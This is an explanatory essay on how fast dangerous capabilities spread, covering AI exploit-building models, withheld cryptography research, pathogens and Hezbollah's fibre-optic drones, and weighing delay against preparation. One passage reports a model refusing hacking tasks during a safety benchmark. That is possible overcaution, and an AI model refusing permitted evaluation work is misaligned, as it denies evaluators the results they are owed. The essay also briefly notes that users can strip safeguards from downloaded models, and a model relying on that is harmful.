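Secrecy is an exception. When a government hides a discovery that it could have published for everyone to use, the whole interval until someone rediscovers it counts as delay. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, found a method of encryption. Three academics in America independently published the same method, now known as RSA, in 1977, four years later. By 1974, IBM researchers had found differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, but they kept quiet about it after talks with the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, sixteen years later.

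### The NSA's request about cryptography

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had made a similar request to OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency asked them to pause their work on cryptography and to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate with it.

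*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private discussions to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computation. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

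OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The NSA wanted the companies not to make certain discoveries, or at least not to share them, and discoveries are even harder to count than files. A company that locks up its notes can't stop another company from finding the same mathematics. Differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for sixteen years, but that is a poor guide to how long such a secret would last now, because few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974 and they had no AI models to help them.

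If progress depends mainly on how capable the model is, the gap between models is a better guide to the delay. Google already had some of the same results, so the delay among the leading American companies may be close to zero. A developer using the best open-weight models might need about six months to match the leaders' current ability, and longer if the attacks require more computation than it has. A theft of the kind that intelligence officials fear would end the delay sooner.

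## Is it better to delay the spread or to prepare for it?

For AI hacking, preparation matters more than delay. Less than five months after Mythos Preview, an open model nearly matched it at building exploits, and many organisations need longer than that to update their systems. A few more months of delay would mostly help the defenders who are almost ready. Defenders also don't always use the time they have. Israel had more than a year's notice of Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones, but its soldiers still faced the drones without protective nets.

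### The case for keeping AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for delay. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think rival powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider terrorist groups and small pariah states less predictable, so they argue that governments have to keep the most dangerous capabilities from them.

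Toner sets out the usual reasoning for such a policy in five steps:

1. AI keeps getting better at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen.
3. Enough people want to cause such harm that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and one attack could kill thousands or millions.
5. Strict nonproliferation is therefore the only answer.

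She accepts everything except the conclusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that society can't reliably stop such attacks because attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water systems can run for years or decades with known flaws, because operators can't interrupt them, the software's maker has gone out of business or other equipment needs the old version. Software that gets frequent updates, such as Chrome, is much safer. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and would restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

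The proposed controls start with chips. Sellers would need a licence and would have to report every resale, and inspectors would check that chips were at their recorded locations. Chips could also estimate their location by timing signals from known landmarks, and switch off in the wrong country. AI companies would protect their models' parameters from terrorists and from employees who want to publish them, and would build safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests.

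Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of this to work perfectly. They think it implausible that companies could keep model parameters from a superpower, and they worry more about developers publishing them, because terrorists would then have them too.

### Controls that have to keep tightening

Toner's objection is based on the falling cost of a fixed capability. She thinks chip controls could limit who builds the most advanced systems, which need hundreds of thousands of chips, but that they are useless against a terrorist with eight chips in a basement. In 2025 she wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The newer Epoch scores suggest a lag of about a year for the best models that fit on one gaming card.

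Toner would treat the time before a new capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, and would lengthen it. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, which delays the date when everyone has the capability. They can also predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. In April 2025, Toner thought models were already so close to helping novices make known pathogens that defenders should start work.

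The two sides may disagree less than it seems. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time. But she thinks Hendrycks and colleagues do mean to restrict access indefinitely.

### Is AI like uranium?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology and no equivalent of enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. They expect the concentration of chip-making in a few companies to be temporary. They also argue that AI's value rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. This difference matters more for armies, which have to compete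 with one another, than for terrorists, who need only a model good enough for a particular attack.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls give governments time before competitors catch up, and that governments should decide how to use that time. They also warn that controls encourage buyers to find substitutes, as Turkey did when it built its own armed drones.

### What control costs

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation would require increasingly intrusive rules. They estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. Governments would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and limit access even to closed models to make that gap longer.

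Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these it does, the more justification they think it needs. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 did all three. Officials acted before anyone had reported an attack, cut off Anthropic's customers, and issued the order in a private letter. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that each restriction leads to a stricter one, but the government lifted this one after eighteen days, so escalation isn't inevitable.

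Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. Governments could try to slow the spread and prepare for it at the same time, since tracking chips doesn't prevent a hospital from updating its software. But the two compete for officials' attention. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an American president acting alone can restrict a few companies, while better defences need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

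### Can newer models defend against older ones?

Some people think defenders will stay ahead as long as they have better models than attackers do. A company could use this year's best model to find and fix every flaw that last year's model could exploit. Toner says this can work to some extent in some cases and treats it as one part of preparing.

Preparation has worked best for software whose makers look for flaws and ship fixes quickly, as in Mozilla's work on Firefox with Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan give the older example of fuzzers, free programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down major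 websites before defences improved.

Hospitals, schools and small government agencies may not get that benefit, because finding a flaw is of little use if nobody installs the fix. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web summarises the exchange). Both can be right, since some defenders can adapt faster than hospitals.

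In biology, a better model saves less time. It might design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first authorisation.

### What preparing involves

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They divide it into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or more costly; defence, which stops an attempted attack from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

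Police cooperation across borders makes attacking a power grid riskier, and better security can keep attackers out of the control system. If they get in anyway, spare equipment and a repair plan shorten the blackout. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an attack could burn out transformers that take years to replace, so a utility might do well to stockpile some. Spare transformers help whichever AI model the attackers used, and they also help after a storm.

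Toner suggests warning infrastructure operators about AI-driven threats, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from a large attack. For biology, she lists disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

She also admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. One of her fears is that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to that, because it shares its base model with GLM-5.2, which was already public. If somebody published a cheap way to get the same gains, defenders would have almost no buffer.

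### How much of the time is usable?

A simple sum gives a rough idea of whether a defender can be ready before attackers have a capability:

usable time = diffusion lag + advance warning − time to notice, decide and deploy

The lag is the time from a capability's first demonstration until attackers have it. Advance warning is any time before the demonstration when defenders already expected the capability. If putting a defence in place takes longer than the lag and the advance warning combined, the difference is how long attackers have the capability before the defence is ready.

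The table uses the 140 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's parameters, and assumes no advance warning. For the browser maker, it assumes a week to get organised, a month to find and fix flaws, and 19 days before the fixes are released, which was the median wait for Firefox fixes in Anthropic's tests. The times for the company and the hospital are guesses.

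| Defender | Lag | Notice and decide | Deploy | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with early access | 140 days | 7 days | 49 days | 84 days |
| Company that takes two months to update | 140 days | 90 days | 60 days | −10 days |
| Hospital that updates its devices once a year | 140 days | 90 days | Up to 365 days | As low as −315 days |

Delaying the spread by another 30 days, the length of the government's voluntary review, would put the company 20 days ahead, but the hospital would still be up to 285 days late. Updating its devices every three months would help the hospital much more, cutting its shortfall to about 41 days. The browser maker is ready in either case.

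Advance warning could help the hospital even more. Toner published her essay about a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A hospital that had started preparing when the essay was published would have finished about 50 days before GLM-5.3 came out. But few hospitals would spend money in response to a general warning about a capability that nobody had yet demonstrated.

Once attackers have the model, a company's exposure depends on whether it can install each published fix before they turn it into an exploit. If attackers need two days and the company needs eleven, it is exposed for nine days every time. A one-off effort during the buffer can clear a backlog of old flaws, but after that only faster updates help.

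### Israel and the fibre-optic drone

Israel had much longer to prepare than the hospital did. About 19 months passed between Russia's first large-scale use of fibre-optic drones in August 2024 and Hezbollah's first attack footage of the renewed fighting in March 2026.

Gal Winter had already argued in an Israeli army journal in 2022 that ground troops needed their own air defences against drones, according to Berman's (2026) Times of Israel analysis, *Hunted by drones it should have seen coming*. Winter doubted that the army would provide them, because it had not recently fought a ground campaign that demonstrated the need. Late that year, Ukraine began inviting Israeli engineers to study Iranian drones, its former defence minister Oleksii Reznikov told Shomrim for *Israel Dismissed Ukrainian Warnings About Iranian Drones and Declined Offers of Assistance*.

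Later warnings were more specific. In the New York Times article *Hezbollah’s Fiber-Optic Drones Expose Cracks in Israeli Defenses*, Rasgon and Odenheimer (2026) reported that officers had predicted by 2024 that Hezbollah would use fibre-optic cable. They also reported that Ukrainian officers visited Israel in January 2025, 14 months before Hezbollah's footage, to explain how they dealt with Russian drones.

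#### What Israel did in between

Israel did respond, but mostly in ways that did not protect troops in the field. Berman writes that in 2024 the army announced a gun system to defend sensitive sites against drones. In 2025 it reopened a battalion armed with Chaparral anti-aircraft missiles, which it had closed 22 years earlier, to train alongside ground troops. Israel Hayom's *Hezbollah drone threat exposes gaps in Israel's air defenses* (2026) reports that the defence ministry also held competitions among arms companies, and that some of the equipment they showed entered service. Officials told the newspaper that detection and interception had improved significantly. In the months before the war, military intelligence and the army's Northern Command ranked Hezbollah's drones as the main threat in the north.

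When drones began attacking Israeli soldiers daily in April 2026, the army still had not hung nets over stationary troops and equipment, a simple protection that is routine in Ukraine. On 11 April the defence ministry publicly asked for ideas and gave companies a week to reply, according to Calcalist's *Israel bets on lasers and nets in drone arms race*. One industry official complained that companies had been submitting proposals for nearly two years and nothing had happened.

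Companies that sell these systems have an interest in saying so, and Calcalist adds that their products struggled in tests against fibre-optic drones. But the army's own account also points to a late start. Israel Hayom's *IDF troops improvise solutions as Hezbollah drone threat grows* (2026) reports that the army drew up a dedicated plan only in April and had previously treated the drones as part of border defence.

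In *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat*, Diamond (2026) reported for CNN in late June that the Israeli army had since put up hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting and given soldiers shotguns. Hezbollah's drones had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers since March, a third of Israel's deaths in Lebanon.

| Part of the sum | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
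| Diffusion lag | August 2024 to March 2026 | 19 |
| Time to notice | August 2024 to January 2025 | −5 |
| Time to decide | January 2025 to April 2026 | −15 |
| Time to deploy nets and shotguns | April to June 2026 | −2 |
| Usable time | | −3 |

January 2025 is a late date for when Israel noticed the threat, since officers had warned of the drones in 2024. An earlier date would shorten the time to notice and lengthen the time to decide by the same amount. If commanders had decided within three months of the Ukrainian visit, Israel would have had the nets up about nine months before the first footage.

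#### What earlier action could have achieved

Nets would not have saved everyone, because troops on the move can't stay under them. Shotguns only work if soldiers know a drone is coming. Ran Kochav, a reserve brigadier general, said Israel already had suitable detection technology, including sensors that recognise the sound of propellers, but had not widely deployed it along the northern border (The Journal's *Hezbollah adopts a new weapon*, an Associated Press report). But DW reported in May that Russia and Ukraine had still not found a way to detect fibre-optic drones. Israel could therefore have had nets, shotguns and practised drills in time, but probably not a reliable way to detect the drones.

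Israel also had hopes for Iron Beam, a laser system that the Israeli arms company Rafael delivered in December 2025. One industry executive told Calcalist that the defence ministry's research directorate seemed to be relying on it. Five months after delivery, it was still not fully operational, and there were doubts that it could move with troops.

Former officials say Israel had more pressing concerns, above all Iran's ballistic missiles. Shachar Shochat, a former air defence commander, told the New York Times that Hezbollah's drones are a tactical threat that can kill soldiers but not defeat Israel. That is a fair reason to fund missile defence first, but it does little to justify not buying nets.

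The army's division of responsibility explains more. Officers told Calcalist that ground forces outside Israel are responsible for low-flying threats but had not expected to stay in Lebanon for long, and that the air force's priorities dominate purchasing. Guy Hazut, a reserve general who led an army effort to learn from recent wars, told the Times that the security establishment "needs a slap in the face to wake up".

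A ceasefire on 26 June gave Israel another chance to prepare, but it also gives Hezbollah time. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026), the group has at least 90 drone operators in southern Lebanon and could train a new one in about two months. When Israeli units began moving at night, Hezbollah fitted drones with thermal cameras. In July the institute judged that Israel was still largely reacting to each change and should prepare for the next one.

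### Which claims the lags can test

The measured lags support Toner's claim that a fixed capability soon becomes cheap, at least for AI models and small drones. Kapoor and Narayanan's "at most a few months" fits building exploits, where the head start lasted 4.6 months, but is too short for long, multi-step attacks, on which open models had probably not caught up after six months. The record of export controls supports Horowitz and Kahn's view that such controls delay a technology's spread, usually by months to a few years, but don't stop it.

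The lags weaken the case for tracking chips to stop terrorist hackers, because a group can download a model and rent a server. They also support Hendrycks and colleagues' judgement that publishing the parameters of a dangerous model may be worse than losing them to a rival superpower. Only a few developers, most of them Chinese, build the strongest open models, so an agreement with them might delay the spread for longer than chip inspections would.

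Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes that the United States and China agree on common limits on what models will do. Otherwise, malicious users can choose the least restrictive model, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Models' restrictions can differ greatly. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark, while GLM-5.2 accepted them. But users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so an agreement would also have to cover which parameters developers publish.

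The lags don't indicate whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given model, how many people would attempt mass murder, or how much freedom a month of delay is worth. No novice is known to have made a dangerous virus with AI's help, so that lag has no end date yet, and waiting for one would mean waiting for an attack.

Inspectors have less to look for in biology than in nuclear weapons. Replying to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution notes that work in laboratories and on computers lacks the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. But orders for synthetic DNA can be screened. Toner lists this screening among her defensive measures, Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend it, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for AI safeguards. Governments can strengthen it without first settling whether to delay the spread or prepare for it.
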